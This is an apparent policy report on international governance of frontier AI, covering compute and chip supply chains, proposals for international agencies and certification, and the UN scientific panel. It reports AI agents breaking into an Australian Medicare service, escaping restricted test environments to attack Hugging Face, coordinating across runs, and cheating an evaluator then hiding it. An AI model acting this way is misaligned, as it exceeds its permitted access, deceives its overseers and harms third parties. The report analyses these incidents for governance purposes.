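# International governance of advanced AI: international bodies, strategic alliances and special economic zones

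## What frontier AI needs and how states govern it together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and program code to producing images. Developers now also turn such systems into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A few companies, almost all in the United States and China, make the leading systems. Other states use them, supply parts for them or host the data centers where they run. International governance of frontier AI covers how all these states set common rules, check one another's conduct and decide who may have the necessary chips.

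The most advanced AI systems of late 2026 are far more capable than those of two years earlier. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. By September it had reached 94%, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). Developers reportedly generate three quarters of their new code with AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own and at scale.

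### Why the effects cross borders

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training did, so Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect regulators to struggle to find every machine running a given model. Hackers or insiders can steal the weights and take them abroad. Some developers publish the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can recall these open-weight models. Users can also remove their safeguards more easily. A national rule against AI help with biological weapons does little about a copy run in another country. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

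Loss of control is a different worry. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the abilities this would require. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and compromised infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. That incident falls well short of loss of control, but an agent that moves between networks can do so across national borders.

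States also depend on foreign suppliers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods or technology may go to certain buyers or countries. Goujon and colleagues describe a backlash among middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real influence or assets in AI. Their governments had seen their own firms lose a service because of a decision in Washington.

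### Compute, and why states can govern it

Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. The processing power this requires is called compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros) and that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

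Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer knows the planned number of operations before training starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards, when the weights may already be a target for theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. However, a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data appeared in February 2025, and the institute projects around 30 by the start of 2027. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to ability, since developers now get much of their improvement after the initial training, partly by letting a model compute for longer over each answer.

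Compute remains easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues base this claim on four properties of compute.

- **Detectability.** Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, with power and cooling to match. The largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States, can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and reckons that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.
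- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, and work for one user takes capacity away from the rest. A published algorithm has neither feature. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. New Carlisle holds the equivalent of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, at a capital cost of some $35 billion. No comparable measure exists for talent.
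- **Concentration of supply.** Belfield compares AI with nuclear technology, where each sensitive item on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

The case has limits, and Sastry and colleagues list several themselves. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. A small specialised model, such as one built for military use, could be dangerous while staying well below a compute threshold. States that cannot buy chips have a strong incentive to smuggle them or build their own supply chain.

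Control over chips can slow a rival and raise its costs, but it does not ensure that the rival's models will be less capable, as China shows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, against 72% in the United States. Yet Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries as equal in AI models, on an index that counts adoption as well as performance, and they describe China's open-weight models as cheap and close to the frontier. Chinese developers have partly got around the chip shortage by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Control over chips works best on the very largest training runs, before the weights exist.

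### The supply chain, from mine to model

The chain starts with minerals. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, locates the mines and refineries mainly in China, Australia, Brazil, Chile, Peru, South Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Norway and Canada. China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, so ore mined elsewhere often passes through Chinese plants.

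Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips with software that comes mainly from US firms and from Siemens in Europe. Huawei designs chips in China. To make chips, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and other critical machinery.

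Fabrication, the next step, is the most concentrated part of the chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, though it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type supplied by Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. For chips in general, packaging and testing take place mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which in late 2025 was probably memory. Newcomers have little spare capacity to draw on, because four American designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in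 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The finished chips go into data centres, most of them in the United States, with China a distant second. Electricity is the main constraint on data centres. Goujon and colleagues find that power grids in the United States and its partner countries are already straining, while China leads in energy. A country with spare power and land therefore has something to offer even if it makes no chips. The models at the end of the chain also come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese firms.

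No state controls every stage of the chip supply chain, but several control a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that a state can cut others off. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. The Netherlands and the United States have kept advanced lithography machines from China, and in 2023 China put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

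### Three instruments: body, alliance and zone

An international body is an organisation or standing forum that states create or join for a shared task. It can set common rules, assemble evidence and organise tests, even for states that distrust one another. The widest example so far is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for which the UN convened all 193 member states and which first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). An international body usually has nothing it can withhold, since it owns no chip factories, and its rules apply to companies only through its members' laws.

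An alliance is a smaller group of states that coordinate their policies on chips, minerals, capital or other inputs. Its members can grant or deny access to what they control. The leading example is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute sees it as dividing the world into allies, who help build the supply chain, and clients, who may buy from it on terms that Washington sets. Allies get priority in a disruption. This power depends on narrow membership, so an alliance can hardly claim to write rules for the states it excludes.

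A special economic zone is a bounded area in which a state applies different rules on tax, trade, land, permits or regulation. The host state can create one under its own law, without first needing a general international agreement. A zone can speed up construction of a data centre or a mineral refinery, but its special rules apply only within its boundary, and it gives the host no say over how foreign companies train their models. Zones and alliances can overlap. For example, under Pax Silica, the United States plans allied industrial zones that it calls Economic Security Zones.

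Belfield proposes pairing an international body with a supply agreement so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safeguards and monitor whether states keep them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified, so the chip exporters would enforce the agency's standard. Both remain proposals, and the design depends on two conditions that may not hold. The few exporting states would have to put the common standard above their own commercial and strategic interests, and frontier AI would have to keep needing chips that the excluded states cannot make. The exporters are in a strong position on the second condition for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

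### Binding and non-binding agreements

States can make a joint commitment through a binding or a non-binding agreement. A binding agreement, or treaty, creates duties under international law, so a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong and other parties may demand a remedy. A non-binding agreement only records what governments intend. Governments can conclude one quickly, often without a vote in parliament, and revise it as the technology changes, but a state that abandons it breaks no law. Pax Silica is non-binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute calls it a declaration of intent that neither creates nor removes any policy instrument.

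International law has no legislature above governments, so a treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it. A government can stay out of the talks, decline to sign, or sign but never ratify the treaty (formally accept its duties). Many treaties also let a party leave after giving notice. For AI, this matters most with the United States and China, because if either rejects rules on frontier training, those rules would leave out much of the activity they were meant to cover. Many other countries have had little to accept or refuse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

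A state that refuses to sign international declarations can still be affected by other states' laws. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule, for instance, extends American export controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology, so companies in that state may be unable to buy chips. Signing a non-binding text also gives a state no enforceable claim to supplies.

### The decisions that follow

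A government that wants to act with others must first decide what it needs an international body to do, because a body that provides scientific evidence is quite different from one that inspects data centres. It then needs a source of evidence that its partners also accept, and a forum for agreeing on rules and tests. If the aim is to limit AI development, the United States and China have to negotiate the limit, and each will want to know beforehand how it could catch the other cheating.

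A state that wants access to the supply chain has to weigh what an alliance would give it against the freedom it would lose, then decide whether to join and what to ask for in return. Suppliers and host states must agree on security terms before advanced chips go into data centres abroad. A host should settle these terms before it designs a special economic zone, chooses which permits to speed up and what protection to require in exchange, and judges whether the zone serves its own population as well as its foreign partners.

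## Deciding what an international body should do

The powers, money and access that an international body needs depend on its job. A panel that summarises research mainly needs good scientists. A body that inspects data centres needs a legal right to enter them, staff who understand what they find there, and states willing to act on the findings. Governments that start from a famous model, such as "an IAEA for AI", can easily skip deciding what the new body should do.

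*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions could perform and groups them into four possible institutions. The table below differs from that list by treating enforcement as a separate function and adding emergency response.

| Function | Problem it answers | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Governments disagree about the risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
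| Setting standards | National rules conflict, or fall below a safe minimum | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Inspecting | States cannot tell whether others keep their promises | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Enforcing | A state can gain by breaking the rules | UN Security Council; flight bans by national regulators |
| Responding to emergencies | The affected country finds out late or not at all | Notification of nuclear accidents |
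| Running joint research | The work costs too much for one country, or nobody pays for it | European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) |
| Sharing benefits | Countries without leading AI firms lack access | IAEA technical aid; Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

### Assessing the science

The IPCC has no power over any state, but its reports are influential because of how governments approve them. Governments nominate the experts, and the scientists write the assessment. State representatives and scientists then go through the key documents line by line, and every amendment has to agree with the underlying scientific report. A government that has approved a sentence this way can hardly dismiss it afterwards. The panel costs little, since governments fund it through voluntary contributions and the authors are unpaid. It also needs no special access, because it works from published research.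 Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote the latest assessment at the time, using some 14,000 papers.

Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner than climate research, and companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Climate science is also an established discipline, which gives the IPCC's experts some protection from the governments that nominate them. Ho and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent. Their AI counterpart to the IPCC, a Commission on Frontier AI, would therefore have to stimulate research as well as summarise it, by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and developing shared concepts. They consider the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach consensus. Less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology, but they would have less political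 authority. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does part of this work.

### Setting standards and certifying states

ICAO is a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for aviation. It audits how well each state supervises its own airlines and airports, and it publishes the results. Member states pay for it through compulsory contributions. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, so it relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies. A state whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

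Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to do the same for AI. Their International AI Organization would certify states, and leave the supervision of firms to each state's own regulator. The scheme would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian frontier AI, which excludes systems that governments build for the military or intelligence services.
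2. Each state gives a domestic regulator the power to apply those standards to its firms.
3. The organisation audits the state's system and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.
5. After some lead time, a state has to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

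The last step addresses a common weakness of international enforcement, which is that each state would normally rather leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. Here a state that stopped enforcing would lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

Certifying states also protects commercial and military secrets, because foreign inspectors do not need to examine a developer's systems. States have reason to worry about losing these secrets, since Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The organisation could monitor firms for countries that cannot afford their own regulator. A smaller group of states could start and admit others later.

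There are several problems with applying the aviation model to AI. Officials can turn away an aircraft when it lands, but a customs officer cannot see whether a foreign AI system helped design a car part. The threat of exclusion is also weak against the United States and China, which supply most of the leading systems and are huge markets themselves. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states will have effective regulators at home, without which there is little to certify. Ho and colleagues warn that negotiating standards among many countries tends to be slow, while systems at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next.

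Still, the link to trade is the strongest feature of this proposal, because a body that only publishes standards gives a reluctant state little reason to follow them. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties that found those with a trade component were much more likely to have the intended social and economic effects.

The second institution Ho and colleagues describe, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They leave open how intrusive the monitoring should be. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, accept audits of their regulators, or allow inspections of large data centres. Agreement is harder to reach on the more intrusive options.

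Voting rules matter as much as the mandate. Powerful states may stay out of a body where they can easily be outvoted, and weaker states may reject one that powerful states control. Founders can weight votes by economic size, give some states permanent board seats or require consensus, which in practice also favours powerful states. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten states that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would secure seats for the United States and China, but someone would have to choose the other eight states.

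### Inspecting and enforcing

The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Compulsory contributions from member states cover its regular budget, and voluntary ones pay for much of its technical aid. Its inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have agreed by treaty to let them in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also gives states a practical reason to agree, since Article III forbids its parties to export nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material.

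These powers took time to build. The agency began in 1957 with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Its enforcement powers are still limited. It can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the great powers often disagree. That route looks especially weak for frontier AI, because the United States and China can each veto a Council resolution.

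Belfield nevertheless builds on the IAEA and the NPT. He proposes four institutions, including the agency and the chip agreement described earlier, and each rewards participants with access to advanced chips.

**Domestic regulation** comes first. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment, perhaps for approval. They would also have to protect their models from theft. Large data centres would report how customers use their chips, and independent testers would examine models before release. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model.

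The International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules. It could grow out of cooperation between AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems. The institutes' shared test methods would first become standards, then the agency would monitor compliance remotely, and finally it would inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology.

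The Secure Chips Agreement would copy Article III of the NPT. Its parties would first register advanced chips and record who holds each one, so that they could trace smuggled chips to the last responsible owner. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow, and an export ban would come only in the final stage. States could not easily evade the ban by stockpiling, because chips soon become outdated. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the rules would affect only about one in 400,000 chips.

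**A US-led allied partnership** of governments and companies would train frontier models jointly. It would focus more on research than on inspection, and it is the least developed of the four as an instrument of international control.

Belfield acknowledges three main objections to the chip agreement: it would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, it would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not, and it could antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in. That is a fair point against the current export controls. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. Such an agency might prevent a third country from becoming a haven for unregulated training, but its rules would not cover China,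 one of the two leading AI powers.

Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the proposals by Belfield and by Ho and colleagues both depend on checks that are not yet technically reliable enough for an international agreement. A government could begin the domestic steps now, but it should not promise its partners inspections that nobody can yet carry out.

### Running joint research and sharing its benefits

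CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Its member states pay in proportion to national income, and in return their scientists use equipment that most of those countries could not have at home. CERN needs no powers over other states to provide this.

Frontier AI has similar costs to a particle accelerator but far greater military and commercial value. Sharing an accelerator gives away little of strategic importance, whereas a researcher with full access to a frontier model could copy its weights. Belfield therefore considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He considers the F-35 fighter aircraft a better precedent, because the United States develops it with allies whose access depends on their contribution. However, the F-35 programme is notorious for delays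 and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks his allied partnership above purely private and purely national projects on five criteria, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and his high mark for avoiding rivalry is doubtful. China would probably feel threatened by a project of this size that excluded it, whether one government or several ran it.

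A body could instead limit itself to safety research, an option Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project. It would recruit leading researchers, give them large amounts of compute and negotiate access to companies' models. Much of the work carries little risk of the models being stolen, because researchers can develop tests through an ordinary online connection, and those who study a model's internal workings can often use older models. A harder problem is that the project might draw scarce experts away from the companies, where they can see how developers build new systems and can influence the work. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as a partial remedy.

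Sharing the benefits of AI requires another kind of institution. The Frontier AI Collaborative, the last of the four proposed bodies, would buy or develop AI systems for countries that the market serves poorly. It would resemble Gavi, which pools money and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. But an AI system is harder to put to use than a vaccine, which can be given wherever there is a clinic to administer it. The system needs electricity, internet connections, trained people and local firms that can adapt it, and these may cost far more than the system itself. The most capable systems can also be misused, so wider access may spread dangerous abilities.

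Membership of a collaborative could reward countries for accepting safety rules, much as the IAEA combines technical aid with safeguards. Many countries have no frontier developer and would gain little from a body that only regulates. Access to models or compute would give them a reason to join, but only if the body has something valuable to distribute.

### Testing the nuclear analogy

Many of these plans borrow from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The usual criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the field, that AI changes faster than institutions can, and that governments do not agree on the danger, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima had left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

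Belfield answers some of this by pointing out that inspectors can find the hardware behind a frontier training run, and that tests of new models can produce evidence that governments might agree on. His answer is weaker once training has finished, because a thief can copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium. The comparison with nuclear material therefore supports controls on training much better than it supports controls on use.

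Hatz concludes that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology remains useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious plans seem open to discussion and shows what to avoid. However, she included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of the writers had therefore already decided that the comparison was worth making, which somewhat favours her conclusion.

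The cautionary cases are the most valuable part of Hatz's review. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, attribute the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb.

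This history suggests a problem for the Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows the export rule of the NPT but is politically closer to the Baruch Plan, because the countries that already lead would write the conditions for everyone else. China would probably not accept such an arrangement unless it and the United States shared an interest in restraint. Until then, the agreement is better understood as a stricter form of export control among allies.

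### One central body or several

The proposal *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for a single strong organisation that can make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. Domestic AI policies affect other countries, and one organisation could deal with these effects consistently. It would also help small states, which cannot send experts to many forums, and it could link its functions by offering aid to members that accept inspections. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that separate or overlapping forums could make a global consensus on standards harder to reach.

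A central body can move only as fast as its members agree, and a dispute in one area can stall its work in others. Some functions are also hard to combine in one body. A scientific panel depends on open debate and broad membership, while an inspectorate must keep secrets. If the same body both assessed a risk and punished states for causing it, governments would have a strong reason to interfere with the assessment.

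Several of the works Hatz reviews expect or recommend a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Aviation already works roughly this way. Trager and colleagues attribute its safety to a network of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports, with ICAO setting common minimum standards. Smaller groups can also start sooner, though Ho and colleagues caution that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to recruit others later.

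For frontier AI, several international bodies are currently better than one. Governments can agree on a scientific report or an emergency contact long before they agree on inspections, and the easier tasks need not wait. The bodies should at least share definitions and accept one another's test results. Otherwise, companies will repeat the same tests for each body, and states will pick whichever has the weakest requirements.

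### Applying the functions to the Medicare breach

Emergency response gets little attention in these proposals. In Hatz's review, incident reporting comes up only under domestic regulation. Nuclear law has an international model, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state where it happens must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA.

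An incident in Australia shows why AI may need something similar. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

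| Period | Length | What happened | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | A duty to monitor internal agents |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A deadline for a first notice |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The notice travelled from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | A staffed emergency contact |

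After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI began reviewing past agent runs and found the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an address for public tips, which staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, checked once a day.

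The direct damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the agent had found a way to run instructions on a government server without a password. Services Australia could still confirm a vulnerability on 15 September, so for almost three months anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it.

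Most of the functions would have made little difference to the breach. A scientific panel does not investigate single incidents, and an inspector visiting a data centre would have been unlikely to spot one agent among billions of runs. The pre-release tests in Belfield's plan would not have covered an agent that OpenAI used only internally. A safety standard could have prevented the breach if it had required developers to restrict what internal agents can reach online. Certification of the kind Trager and colleagues propose would then have put pressure on the United States to enforce that standard.

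Emergency response would have changed the timing, though a simple duty to report known incidents would have brought the notice forward only to mid-August. Such a duty also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, because the deadline starts when they become aware of one. The law therefore has to require developers to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. It also has to set a deadline in hours for a preliminary notice, with the full account to follow, and name the office that receives the notice. Hatz also cites Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable.

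The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to notify the regulator "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review suggested a new criminal offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. These were still plans in November 2026, and the legislation will have to define "rapidly" in hours.

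An Australian law can put pressure on a company that sells its services in Australia. It has much less influence over a foreign developer with no business there, even though that developer's AI agent could break into an Australian server just as easily. Regulating that developer requires an agreement between states. Each party would have to require developers on its territory to report such incidents to its own regulator, which would have to alert the affected country at once.

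## Agreeing on the evidence: the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments that disagree about what AI systems can do will also disagree about which rules they need. Two international assessments are meant to give them a common set of facts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the benefits and harms of AI across society, while the *International AI Safety Report* focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel. Neither project has the power to enter laboratories or require companies to hand over data.

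### How the UN chose its panel

Governments agreed on the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital cooperation from 2024. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Panel, without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), lays down how people become members:

1. The UN Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications. Member states can also nominate candidates.
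2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members have to keep these disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and genders. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.
4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

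Members serve in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first two are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel works from existing research and publishes one report a year, plus thematic briefs when it sees a need. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. Military AI is outside its mandate, so it cannot assess some of the uses that rival governments fear most from each other. The Assembly gave it no new budget, so the UN has to staff the secretariat from existing resources. States, companies and foundations can donate if the donations are public.

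The appointments were more contentious than the resolution. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

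The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives its reports, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is a weak objection to the Panel, which cannot regulate anything. It makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN take on any role in AI governance. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

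The Panel's members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Despite the American vote, two are from the United States, the same number as from China and from Germany. But many of the companies with the best evidence on frontier AI are American, and the Panel can expect little help from the US government in obtaining that evidence.

### What the preliminary report found

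The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. It published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed.

| Area | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting on its own, and methods of evaluation lag behind | In one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months |
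| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable gains where local staff and infrastructure can support it | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, within an existing care network |
| Economy | Productivity gains need investment in skills and reorganisation, and nobody knows who will capture them | Employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs; Danish data show almost no effect |
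| Security, systems and environment | AI can carry out attacks and is itself a target | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion by AI works at scale and threatens a shared sense of reality | False claims persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few of the world's 7,000 languages well, and companion chatbots have spread faster than evidence on their safety | People have made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries |
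| Management and governance | Governance tools are fragmented and rarely measure their real effect | The Panel counted over 40 types of tool |

The Panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. At the launch, Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

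The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also acknowledges that it cannot yet tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. It found little evidence on whether existing governance tools work, which makes it harder to choose between them.

Most of this was known to specialists. Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary arguing that the report's value lies in the consensus that experts from different countries and disciplines reached in a very short time. The report does show signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives this figure only for the United States and compares it with 1940. Officials quoting the report should take figures from the chapters.

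### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, to a single incident. OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, in separate runs and with restricted network access. Between May and July the agents got round the restrictions, communicated between runs, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for that purpose, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

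The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 21 July, according to Masaracchia on the website DataEthics.

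The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An earlier database entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), adds that nobody stole customer data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported more cautiously that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face was still checking whether this affected customers. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It had logged more than 17,000 attack events, but when it tried to analyse them with frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work.

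### What the Panel concluded, and what it left open

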